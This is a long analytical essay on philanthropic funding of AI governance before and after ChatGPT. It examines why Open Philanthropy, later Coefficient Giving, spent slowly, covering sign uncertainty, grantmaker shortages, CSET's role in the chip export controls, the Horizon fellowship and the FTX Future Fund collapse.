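One reader asked why longtermism mattered here, since people who care mainly about those alive today also think that everyone dying would be terrible. Another replied that this argument holds only if the risk is high. At one chance in 10,000 each year, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years, and the danger would barely shorten anyone's life. The arithmetic is right, but many people in the field thought the risk from AI was far higher. A funder looking for longtermists in 2021 had fewer people to choose from than one looking for people who feared that AI might kill them.

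### No agreement on what would help

Open Philanthropy didn't have a clear set of goals. If it had, it could have paid anyone who was pursuing them well, whatever their philosophy. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement on which ones would do more good than harm. They even disagreed about whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had become experienced enough to have views.

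Open Philanthropy called the underlying problem "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether a campaign would do good or harm even if it succeeded. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make countries richer and more cooperative, or it might leave them less time to prepare.

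Open Philanthropy used two imaginary grants of $1 million each to illustrate how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Both have a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. The first otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average, or $25,000 per unit. The second has a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth only 20 units on average, or $50,000 per unit. Although the second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, its higher cost per unit may put it below the threshold.

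Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes make up for many failures. The example shows why this tolerance for failure didn't extend to AI policy. A project that backfires does more harm than one that achieves nothing, because it cancels out someone else's success as well as wasting its own budget. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other work, including its grants for technical alignment research.

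In late 2020 the main funder still had no concrete list of the intermediate goals it supported, because its views were changing too fast. It had settled on a few, such as developing better ways to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe, and making people aware of how hard that is. Neither of these goals would have helped a senator decide what to put in a bill.

The same document opened with an example of what a prepared group can achieve. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter then helped draft the law that followed. Nunn recalled that a consensus formed in the Senate within three or four weeks. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped to dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 warheads.

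Open Philanthropy understood the value of having experts ready when politicians became interested. But Carter's group had to work out how to secure loose Soviet warheads, which almost nobody in Washington thought might be good, while Muehlhauser was still trying to identify the equivalent task for AI. He warned readers not to take the story as an argument that the two dangers were alike or that arms control for AI was urgent.

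### Research that was hard to delegate

Open Philanthropy paid for some research on which goals were worth pursuing, but few longtermists were available to do it, and outsiders found the questions hard to take on. Sometimes the work involved information that was risky to spread. More often, Muehlhauser thought, the problem was that researchers would approach a question differently depending on whether they had the very long-term future in mind. For example, a security scholar asked about competition with China might write an excellent paper on the next ten years that didn't help the funder decide what to support.

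Each shortage made the others worse. Clear goals would have let the funder use a much wider range of people, but finding those goals required either researchers it didn't have or research questions that outsiders could answer without sharing its outlook. More money could help only if somebody first eased one of these shortages.

### Build a career and wait for the decisive years

Because nobody knew which goals to pursue, Muehlhauser advised longtermists to learn what they were good at, gain experience and earn credibility, then use their position once the goals became clearer. Like Clarke, he suggested preparing for a "crunch time". If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and to technology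 companies with huge computing resources.

He recommended a technology policy fellowship that Open Philanthropy had designed for people who didn't yet know much about how policy worked. For anyone who wanted to research goals, he suggested studying widely, talking to experienced people and first working in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. This was sensible advice for someone with a decade to prepare, but ChatGPT arrived less than two years later.

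The rush for advice in 2023 didn't prove the forecast wrong, because it may not have been the decisive period he had in mind. He had also said that many of the most important decisions might come before that period. But readers could easily take a range starting in 2025 to mean that governments wouldn't need them for several years.

Muehlhauser had written that several people had tried to identify good goals and that it was very hard. One commenter, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, thought almost nobody had tried. The commenter said there were no published lists of plausible goals, and very few of the scenario exercises and strategic comparisons that are routine in other fields with long horizons. Staff at GovAI, CSET and similar organisations had said that nobody was doing this work and that the lack of it was holding the field back.

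The commenter had found it fairly easy to name a goal that few longtermists would oppose, which was to have key officials well equipped to make good decisions when the time came. That goal led to modest policies, such as making clear who is responsible when an army buys AI software.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, and it had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already agree. He said there wasn't even consensus on making governments better informed about AI, although some of the sceptics thought this would be unimportant rather than harmful.

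Both descriptions could be accurate, and together they are an argument for doing the work in public, because a private memo can't give people who never see it a shared starting point. Open Philanthropy later commissioned the survey of 53 intermediate goals, which suggests it came to see some value in the commenter's approach. The sceptics' objection was that a goal might prove unimportant, not that it might do harm, and this matters for the funder's calculation. By the funder's own reasoning, a programme to educate officials was much closer to the first imaginary grant than to the second.

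### When is it worth waiting?

A simple model makes the case for waiting easier to check. Suppose that a goal, such as licensing, is good with probability p. If it is good, achieving it produces a benefit B, and if it is bad, achieving it does harm H. A funder can act now, or wait until it knows which is true and then act only if the goal is good. If it waits, it misses the policy window with probability w. On average, the two choices are worth:

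- acting now: pB − (1 − p)H
- waiting: (1 − w)pB

Acting is better when the benefit a funder expects to lose by being late, wpB, is greater than the harm it expects to do by being wrong, (1 − p)H.

As an illustration, a funder might put the chance that its goal is right at 0.6 (p), the benefit of acting if it is right at 100 (B) and the harm of acting if it is wrong at 80 (H). Nobody at Open Philanthropy seems to have published real numbers. With these, acting now is worth 60 − 32 = 28. Waiting is worth 60 if the window is certain to stay open, 48 if there is a 20% chance of missing it and 12 if there is an 80% chance. Acting and waiting are worth the same when the chance of missing the window (w) is about 0.53. Which is better depends heavily on how confident the funder is in the goal.

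| Chance that the goal is good | Value of acting now | Act now if the chance of missing the window exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 80% |
| 60% | 28 | 53% |
| 70% | 46 | 34% |
| 80% | 64 | 20% |

Below about 44%, acting now does more harm than good on average, and the funder should wait however likely it is to be late.

The value of w depends on how long a funder needs to prepare, as well as on when the decisive period begins. A funder that learns the right answer in March 2023 still needs staff, a proposal and contacts in government. If getting them takes three years, the funder has to start three years before the window opens. Someone who expected the decisive period to begin in 2025 at the earliest could reasonably have given w a low value in 2021, which makes waiting look right for all but the safest goals, but w was higher than that forecast alone would suggest.

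The model also assumes that the funder will learn the answer by waiting, and the evidence for that was poor. By Muehlhauser's own account, several years of discussion had not obviously produced more clarity or agreement. Suppose the funder has only a 50% chance of learning whether the goal is good, and otherwise faces the same gamble later. Waiting is then worth 44 if the window stays open, and acting now is better if the chance of missing it is above 36%. If the funder would learn nothing by waiting, any chance of missing the window is a reason to act now, provided the gamble is worth taking.

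Acting doesn't necessarily reveal the answer either. Campos and Schiff point out that the field gets little feedback, because an extinction can happen only once and nobody can easily tell which project prevented one. For example, people who know all the main facts still disagree, years later, about whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI did good or harm. Critics argue that it helped OpenAI speed up dangerous technology, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety.

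Waiting for strategic clarity is riskier than it sounds. It becomes clearer with time which companies lead the field and what kind of system they build, but somebody might have to try licensing to find out whether it makes countries more cautious or just moves the work elsewhere.

### Paying for people before choosing a policy

A funder that isn't ready to back a policy can still train people and build institutions that will be useful whichever goal turns out to be right. For example, an adviser who understands both AI and Congress can explain licensing, argue against it or help write a better policy.

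In the model, such an investment reduces the chance of missing the window. With the same illustrative numbers, if an unprepared funder has a 70% chance of being too late, waiting is worth 18 units, less than the 28 from acting now. If trained staff cut that chance to 30%, waiting is worth 42, so preparing beats acting immediately as long as it costs less than 14 units. If there is only a 50% chance of learning the answer, waiting with trained staff is worth about 31, and preparing is better only if it costs less than about three units.

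Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022) describes 15 approaches, including doing research until the situation is clearer, building a network of people ready to advise at a critical moment, and immediately passing laws designed for future AI. Maas leaned towards a mixture, favouring work that produced information, supported several strategies or kept options open. But he would switch to advocating laws for future AI if it was coming extremely soon and the technical safety problem looked reasonably solvable. This matches the model, in which a higher chance of missing the window favours action. One of his readers wanted the community to do more or less everything on the list. Maas agreed that people could combine approaches but noted that some conflict, since one involves talking openly to policymakers about artificial general intelligence and others involve avoiding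 the subject.

Open Philanthropy largely chose preparation. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, published under its new name, Coefficient Giving, describes its early work as building institutions and training experts. CSET is the best example. By 2021 it had produced more than 120 reports, and it said former staff were working in Congress and the White House. GovAI was another investment in people, and Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists training newcomers among the purposes of its $3 million grant in May 2023.

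Uncertainty about whether policy work would help or harm is therefore a good explanation for the lack of campaigns for particular laws, but a much weaker one for the small number of advisers. Open Philanthropy was also willing to spend quickly on recruiting. In 2022 its grants for growing the effective altruism community included $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square, almost twice what it gave CNAS for AI governance that year, and $5 million for scholarships and a summer programme for students. Some of the people recruited might eventually have worked on AI policy, but a student recruited in 2022 was unlikely to be advising a Senate committee in 2023.

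People who already had the right experience were harder to find, and they needed organisations to employ them, which is one reason CSET was worth so much money. Training people could also do more harm than good, because someone who learns about AI at a charity's expense may go to a frontier company and help it move faster. Even so, training people was less risky than backing a single law.

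## What have funders since said about their pace?

Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, has said publicly that it spent too slowly on technical AI safety research in 2024. In his annual letters and his colleagues' posts, he and his colleagues don't directly say whether the funder spent too little on AI governance before ChatGPT. They do explain the early pace, and Berger admits to a hiring mistake that probably slowed governance work too.

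### What "too slow" referred to

Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. In retrospect, he thought "that rate of spending was too slow". One reason was that the funder had trouble hiring senior people, and its outside search for someone to run the programme had failed. It had also been disappointed by its earlier technical grants. Better models were making this research more productive, because researchers could test old predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems, but Berger thought the funder had been slow to account for this.

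None of this settles whether funders were too slow on governance, because a funder could have been wrong to hold back on technical research in 2024 but right to hold back on policy in 2021, when nobody agreed on which laws would help. Berger also thought Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire staff for information security, meaning protection against the theft of model weights. It had recognised early that this mattered, but for several years nobody there was clearly responsible for it.

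Berger is much happier with the early years. In the same letter he recalled that in 2016 Holden Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that view and the field-building that went with it "very prescient in hindsight". He told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets had "aged really well". This is a good defence of the funder's choice of cause but a weaker one of its pace, because an organisation that expected such a large change had more reason than other funders to prepare for it.

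Berger comes closest to explaining the pace before 2023 in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), where he wrote that the early work was "bottlenecked at first by both a lack of talent and strategic clarity". Muehlhauser had given the same explanation in 2021. Neither called the pace a mistake. In their 2025 essay for Coefficient Giving, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, wrote that it had given early grantees a lot of freedom and funded people who disagreed with one another, which they considered a strength.

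Cari Tuna, who provided most of the money with her husband, told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that in the early years the team had mostly focused on increasing its capacity to give the couple's money away. That focus applied to malaria and farm animals as much as to AI.

These accounts all describe one funder, and they come from people who run it, work for it or fund it. Other donors interested in AI, such as Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, may judge their own early spending differently.

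### The hiring mistake

The most relevant admission is in Berger's letter about 2023, published in March 2024. He began by claiming some credit for Open Philanthropy, whose grantees had produced the extinction statement and contributed to the Bletchley summit, the US executive order and a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety. He thought that without the funder's earlier efforts, fewer people with AI experience would have been able to help and policymakers would have acted more slowly.

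That seems right, given where Horizon's fellows and CSET's former staff were working. But Berger was comparing what happened with a world in which Open Philanthropy had done nothing, and the harder comparison is with one in which it had done more.

Later in the letter, Berger wrote that the organisation had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks, which includes pandemics as well as AI. Between 2019 and 2022 its grants in this area grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each was handling at least three and a half times as much money. As a result, he wrote, the organisation didn't have enough staff to take all the opportunities that appeared once people began to worry about AI.

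This criticism concerns decisions made before ChatGPT, and it covers governance only as part of a larger portfolio. It is about the funder's own staff, not the number of think tanks or advocates it funded. The grants grew sevenfold in three years, which was slow only by the funder's own standard.

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. Then the FTX Future Fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy had expected that fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and had planned its own spending accordingly. It paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and resumed them early in 2023, so the pause probably covered the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. It also raised its standard for grants, partly to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX period.

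Open Philanthropy's total grants for catastrophic risks hadn't increased much by the end of 2023, even though its awards to RAND, Horizon and GovAI that year came to about $31 million. The expansion Berger described in 2023 was mostly a large hiring round, so the new grantmakers were arriving after the White House had finished its executive order on AI.

Berger was harder on his organisation about a different cause, lead poisoning in poor countries. Open Philanthropy had been considering the problem since 2019 and had commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but then took another two and a half years to start work in earnest and made only three grants in the meantime. He wrote that each delay had seemed reasonable because the staff were waiting for more information, but that together they made a "painfully long" one. He concluded that the organisation must not let "our own need for confidence"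 stop it from moving quickly.

Berger doesn't apply that lesson to AI governance, where the funder had also waited to learn more. It fits less well there, because Muehlhauser feared that AI policy might backfire, and hardly anyone fears that about reducing lead poisoning. The lesson fits the slow hiring of grantmakers better.

### Surprise at the opposition

On policy, Berger expressed a different kind of regret in 2025. He said governments had shown less interest in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and an organised lobby against safety regulation had formed. He hadn't predicted so much opposition. He found it hard to say how much of it was inevitable, given how much companies were investing in AI and how little visible harm it had done. But he wondered whether advocates had made "avoidable oversteps" and whether the community could realistically have been better prepared for a more hostile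 debate. He gave the first version of a Californian AI bill as his main example of something that had mobilised thoughtful opponents.

Berger left both as questions, and they have different implications for funding. Better preparation might have required more money for political work, while some of the oversteps might have come from groups that already had money and used it badly. Both doubts are about political skill more than the amount spent. Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank there, joined in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

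### Why money had to wait for grantmakers

In March 2024, Berger said he hoped to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. One reader thought the plan might be "wildly conservative", and an Open Philanthropy employee replied that the main reason for the planned pace was a shortage of staff. The organization's employees have given the same explanation ever since.

Grantmakers investigate proposals, recommend which ones to fund and check on the results. Coefficient Giving uses the term "active grantmaking" for when nobody has sent a suitable proposal and its staff decide what organisation ought to exist, look for someone to found it, and persuade that person to take the money. Muehlhauser (2025), in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, wrote that most useful activities had no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders received no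 promising applications. His examples included policy advice and advocacy in several important countries. Finding founders took much more staff time than assessing applications, so a funder with too few grantmakers would tend to support whoever applied.

Ajeya Cotra's experience shows how a small team slows spending. She told 80,000 Hours that when she took over technical safety grants in late 2023, she renewed existing grants fairly quickly, using rules of thumb such as whether the researcher had a good record. She spent the rest of her time trying to thoroughly understand one subject, how to test AI agents, and this led to about $25 million in grants. She accepted that someone less thorough might have funded twice as much across ten subjects.

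Meanwhile Karnofsky, her manager, had left, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI and had less time to discuss her plans. She found it hard to hire people for a programme she was still defining, and suspected she might have worked faster alone. She was burnt out and took a break in September 2024. Open Philanthropy had chosen a careful, demanding way of making grants and had very few people who could do it.

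Peter Favaloro, who was building a new technical safety team, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back spending over the previous year or two. But when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. More grantmakers would have helped only if they could also improve weak proposals or find new founders.

By May 2026 the shortage of grantmakers was delaying more money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

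One commenter, who had sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another supporter of AI safety work, couldn't see how this was possible. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund hired people for a month or two, who directed millions of dollars to groups like these because they seemed good and needed money. If that worked, he asked, why couldn't Coefficient Giving do the same?

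Muehlhauser replied that some groups were looking for other donors to avoid depending on one. He said others could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Others were waiting for an assessment, or had recently received a grant and would have to wait for another assessment. Only the last two explanations are about staff. Coefficient Giving chose its standard, and a lower one would have let the same staff spend more.

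Open Philanthropy could also have given away more money per hour of staff time, as a reader pointed out in 2024. It would have made more bad grants, but it wouldn't have needed to hire anyone. The shortage of grantmakers was real, but how much it limited spending depended on how carefully Open Philanthropy insisted on investigating each grant.

A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's governance team in early 2026, after two and a half years, has given the clearest account from the governance side. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get turned down or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He guessed that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide were working on AI safety grantmaking, and thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. But he joined in 2023, so his account covers the years after governments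 started asking for help.

### From $168 million to more than $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, apparently written by Oehlsen in September 2026, reports a much faster pace. The organisation committed $352 million in August alone, more than the roughly $330 million it had given to the whole AI risk field by 2023. The table combines these totals with the figures for technical research in Berger's 2026 letter.

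| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Remainder, by subtraction | $122 million | $194 million | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

Oehlsen doesn't mention governance when describing the totals, so it is unclear whether they include it. The amount left after technical research looks large for field-building and a security programme that had only recently found an owner, so it may include some governance grants. One of her examples is a $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI, which Muehlhauser, the head of the governance team, helped to recommend. If governance is included, it and everything else outside technical research grew by no more than about 60% combined in 2025, while technical research more than tripled. That would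 fit Berger's letter, in which the admission of slowness was about technical research.

As late as March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might focus on starting organisations that would need money later. Two months later, Muehlhauser expected around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone.

Oehlsen gave two main reasons for the change. She thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years, sooner than she had expected. She also expected a wave of new donations, and wanted the field to be able to use them well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, she wrote, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years".

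Oehlsen's reasoning was about the future, but it also applies to the years before 2023. CSET, for example, was useful to the White House in 2021 partly because it had opened in 2019. It doesn't follow that the funder knew which other organisations to build that early.

Coefficient Giving also changed how it makes decisions, so that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. He is setting up an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. They also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is nearly as large as the whole 2024 portfolio. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as its main constraint, yet it is spending about six times as much as it did two years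 ago, which suggests the old procedures were a large part of the problem.

### A rejected grantee's complaint

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the funders' biggest mistake was paying for too much research and too little advocacy. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which published the first complete licensing bill and shut down in 2025 when it couldn't raise enough money. In a seven-post series on the Effective Altruism Forum that year, he estimated from quick judgments of people's online biographies that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, researchers had already proposed plenty of good policies, but nobody had drafted most of them as legislation or argued for them in Congress.

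Green-Lowe blamed this partly on the grantmakers' backgrounds. He counted about four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate at the main AI safety funders. He also found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation among the AI safety grantmakers at the five largest institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy. He argued that people with research backgrounds would find research easier to judge. Muehlhauser's own examples give this some support. He wrote that four members of his team had each directed a lot of money after joining straight from university or during or soon after graduate school. A commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

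Green-Lowe also complained that the funders had no formal way of scoring applications. He had spent five years helping run grant competitions for homelessness services, where panels awarded points for specific results and published the totals. His centre, by contrast, received letters that explained very little. He never learned how many meetings, press mentions or changes to legislation Open Philanthropy would have expected for the roughly $2 million the centre cost.

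In a polite rejection letter, which he published, Open Philanthropy's staff said they admired the centre's work on policy ideas but doubted its political skill. They thought its lobbying record was better than they had first believed but still not strong enough. They also wrote that several advocacy groups were now doing good work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them. Longview also told him it had found more promising AI policy projects than its donors could support.

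Other grantmakers defended their methods to Green-Lowe. One feared that advocates would chase numerical targets, for example by arranging hundreds of meetings with congressional staff who had no influence. The worry is reasonable, because staff are polite to every visitor. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, disliked what he saw as the centre's habit of conflating unreliable software with AI that might kill everyone. Another said that cost-effectiveness had proved so hard to estimate well that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment.

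Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the outcome, and Open Philanthropy's letter suggests that his centre lost out partly to other advocates, not just to researchers. But the letter also complicates the funder's usual explanation for its pace, because in this case somebody did have time to investigate but there wasn't enough money.

American tax law explains part of the contradiction. The centre was a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of non-profit that can lobby without a fixed limit but whose donors generally get no tax deduction. A donor can therefore have hundreds of millions of dollars for research and much less for lobbying. Some of the imbalance Green-Lowe counted probably comes from that rule rather than grantmakers' preferences. Still, a funder that foresaw a fight in Congress could have started looking several years earlier for donors willing to give without the deduction.

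The centre began work in June 2023, so its experience with funders doesn't show how Open Philanthropy would have handled a similar application in 2020. But if Green-Lowe is right about the grantmakers, hiring more people like them earlier would have led to more research but few more advocates.

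## Would faster spending before 2023 have bought more influence?

An earlier start would probably have given governments more and better-prepared advisers in 2023, but it is unlikely to have led Congress to pass a law on frontier AI. Timing mattered more than the size of the budget because most of the useful advisers of 2023 needed to be in training or in post by about 2021, so a large donation after ChatGPT's release could add few of them.

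### How long money takes to become policy

The clearest case of Open Philanthropy's money contributing to a major AI policy predates ChatGPT. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the policy stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips in China. Several officials behind the policy came from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had launched with a $55 million grant in January 2019, 45 months earlier.

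The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how this happened. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three had joined the administration, as had Jason Matheny. The presidential transition team had instructed them to start work on export controls for the equipment.

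According to a history of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), senior officials approved the strategy in the summer of 2021, and staff had a first plan ready by the end of that year. Departments then argued about the plan for most of 2022. Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway, and that keeping it dependent on American technology would give the United States more leverage. Chipmakers lobbied hard against the controls. One official said that China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 finally "enabled us to pull the trigger".

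CSET's people took about two years to reach the White House and nearly two more to finish a rule. They arrived knowing what they wanted and had the national security adviser's support.

CSET's influence on the design of the controls is well documented. Gregory Allen, an adviser at the think tank CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were the two most influential institutions outside government. But the controls might well have happened without CSET. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and pressed the Dutch to limit exports of chipmaking machines. In 2020 it had also shown that the United States could block sales of goods made abroad with American technology. The commission, which Congress had set up, recommended controls in its own report in 2021, although Matheny was also a member.

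It is also unclear whether the controls made an AI catastrophe less likely. Officials wanted them mainly to keep America's technological and military lead over China. The controls may have kept the most powerful computers in fewer hands, or made the two countries race harder. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the second Trump administration has used the controls to bargain in trade talks. Open Philanthropy's early spending helped produce a large effect, but one that could be good or bad on balance, which is the uncertainty Muehlhauser worried about.

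The Horizon fellowship worked faster. Open Philanthropy ran the programme itself at first, and originally planned to close applications on 15 September 2021, begin training early in 2022 and start most placements that spring or summer. The grant for the first class came in January 2022. The second class applied by September 2022 and started work in the summer of 2023, according to a Horizon post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Fellows therefore started work in Washington about ten months after applying, and the second class started about 18 months after the first grant.

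Only the first class of fellows was in place when ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy lists 15 fellows, ten of whom worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Seven of the AI fellows were at think tanks. The other three were at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a Senate Commerce subcommittee and Senator Heinrich's office. Heinrich's fellow already supported the Senate's AI caucus, so that placement was a good choice even before Schumer turned to Heinrich for help with AI legislation.

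The table gives the latest date each way of adding people would have had to start for the new people to be useful by July 2023, when the White House was working on its executive order and Britain was staffing its taskforce. It assumes that an experienced recruit needs six months in the job to become useful and a new fellow needs a year. The other figures come from CSET and Horizon.

| Way of adding people | Time needed | Latest start |
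|---|---|---|
| Move an experienced specialist to an existing organisation | 6 months | January 2023 |
| Recruit and place a fellow, who then spends a year learning the job | 22 months | September 2021 |
| Found a think tank whose staff move into government | 24 months | July 2021 |
| Found a think tank and wait for its ideas to become a rule | 45 months | October 2019 |

Another new organisation would probably take longer than CSET did, because CSET hired people who already had government experience. Matheny, for example, had run an intelligence research agency. By the time ChatGPT was released, only the first option was still open.

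### What would 100 more people have cost?

Suppose Open Philanthropy had decided to add 100 people to AI governance, roughly doubling the field. It recommended $2,869,940 for the first class of fellows, or about $191,000 each, including their training. In 2023, GovAI spent about $156,000 for each of the 25 staff it had the following spring. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group, laid off most of its staff in 2025 and said it would need about $150,000 a month to restart, or $1.8 million a year.

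At $200,000 each, 100 people would have cost $20 million a year. Hiring them in mid-2022 and keeping them until the end of 2023 would have cost $30 million, the same as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. If managers, offices and failed hires had doubled the cost, it would still have been well below the roughly $102 million that went to CSET.

A funder of this size could have afforded that, but organisations can't always turn money into staff quickly. Horizon's tax filings show income of $11.9 million in 2022, perhaps including money that donors had promised but not yet paid. It ended the year with $11.8 million in assets, nearly three times what it spent in 2023. Another large gift in 2022 would have made Horizon more secure without putting many more fellows in Washington the next summer.

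Congress could have taken more fellows. When Open Philanthropy designed the programme, it noted that 100 congressional offices had wanted one of the 30 fellows from an older science fellowship in 2019. Fellows in another programme, TechCongress, received an average of seven offers each in 2020.

There were probably promising beginners too, though perhaps not 100 at once. In the online discussion *AI strategy career pipeline*, a GovAI staff member wrote that its summer fellowship accepted about 5% of applicants and was turning away people who seemed really promising. The ERA Fellowship, which covered several subjects, also accepted about 5% in 2023 (31 of roughly 600 applicants), according to *Hiring Retrospective*.

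Acceptance rates after ChatGPT are a poor guide to 2021 because interest grew so fast. GovAI's *Talent Systems Specialist* (2024), a job advertisement, says that applications per class rose from 300 to 1,500 in one year. Even with 300 applicants, raising the acceptance rate from 5% to 10% would have added only 15 people. Adding 100 this way would have taken several programmes or several years.

Experienced people were scarcer, and newcomers needed them for training. If each could have trained four newcomers, training 100 would have occupied 25 experienced people, about a quarter of the field. Hurried hiring also has drawbacks. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post-mortem, lists hiring missteps among the reasons the group failed.

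Open Philanthropy also narrowed its own pool of candidates. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022), the advertisement for the second class, listed "sufficient alignment" with the funder's priorities first among the qualities Open Philanthropy wanted besides the right seniority. Dropping this condition would have widened the pool, but more of the fellows might then have spent their careers on other issues.

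Starting the fellowship earlier looks more realistic than hiring 100 people at once. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the idea dated from 2019. Applications for the first class closed in 2021. If the programme had started in 2019, it could have run two more classes before ChatGPT. At the same size and cost, those classes would have added 30 fellows for about $5.7 million. About 20 would have worked on AI, six of them in government, which would have raised the number of AI fellows in government from three to nine.

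Many of the 30 would probably still have been in policy in 2023, with someone else paying their salaries. More than 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Open Philanthropy didn't need to foresee ChatGPT to act sooner, because one of its main grantees had already found the gap. However, the pandemic would have made it difficult to place people in offices in 2020.

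### What could more advisers have changed?

More advisers would have made the least difference in Congress. Republicans controlled the House in 2023 and Democrats the Senate, and the House spent three weeks of October without a speaker. The chip controls met strong resistance even though the president's own staff wanted them and already had the legal power to impose them. A licensing law would also have had to pass both chambers, and licensing divided the AI industry and its critics. A larger field could have given Blumenthal and Hawley a finished bill, but it probably could not have won them the votes to pass it.

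The executive order left more room for improvement. Experienced lawyers might have found a way to include independent testing and a safe harbour for companies that share safety problems, both of which Alstott wanted and didn't get. People placed in the Commerce Department might have helped it finish the rule on foreign cloud customers. But Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months, so a stronger version would have had little time to work unless companies or agencies had kept following it voluntarily.

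EU officials were going to pass the AI Act anyway, and they were still changing the text in December 2023. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates in Brussels mainly pushed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, which it eventually did. OpenAI had sent officials a detailed paper on the subject in September 2022. If a few more independent specialists had been available to answer it, they might have changed binding rules on the largest models.

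Extra technical staff would probably have been most valuable in Britain, where the taskforce had money and the prime minister's attention but at first hardly anyone who understood frontier models. Two or three more specialists might have helped officials avoid their failed request for model weights, and they would have joined an institute that still exists.

These cases suggest that advisers help most when a government has decided to act but doesn't know how. They can do much less when politicians disagree about whether to act, as in Congress.

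### Did holding back avoid mistakes?

For most of 2022, one funder did spend quickly. The FTX Future Fund opened in February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By the end of June, its handful of staff had made more than 250 grants and investments worth about $130 million, partly by letting outside experts choose recipients. In November FTX collapsed, and the fund's staff resigned less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some grantees never received money they had been promised. Others worried that FTX's creditors would demand the money back, and Effective Ventures, a large effective altruist charity, later agreed to return about $27 million.

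The collapse is weak evidence against fast grantmaking, though it is often taken as a warning against it. The fund failed because its main donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken his customers' money, and it closed before anyone could judge most of the grants. The collapse is much better evidence of the danger of depending on one donor. It also damaged the community's reputation at a bad time. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit.

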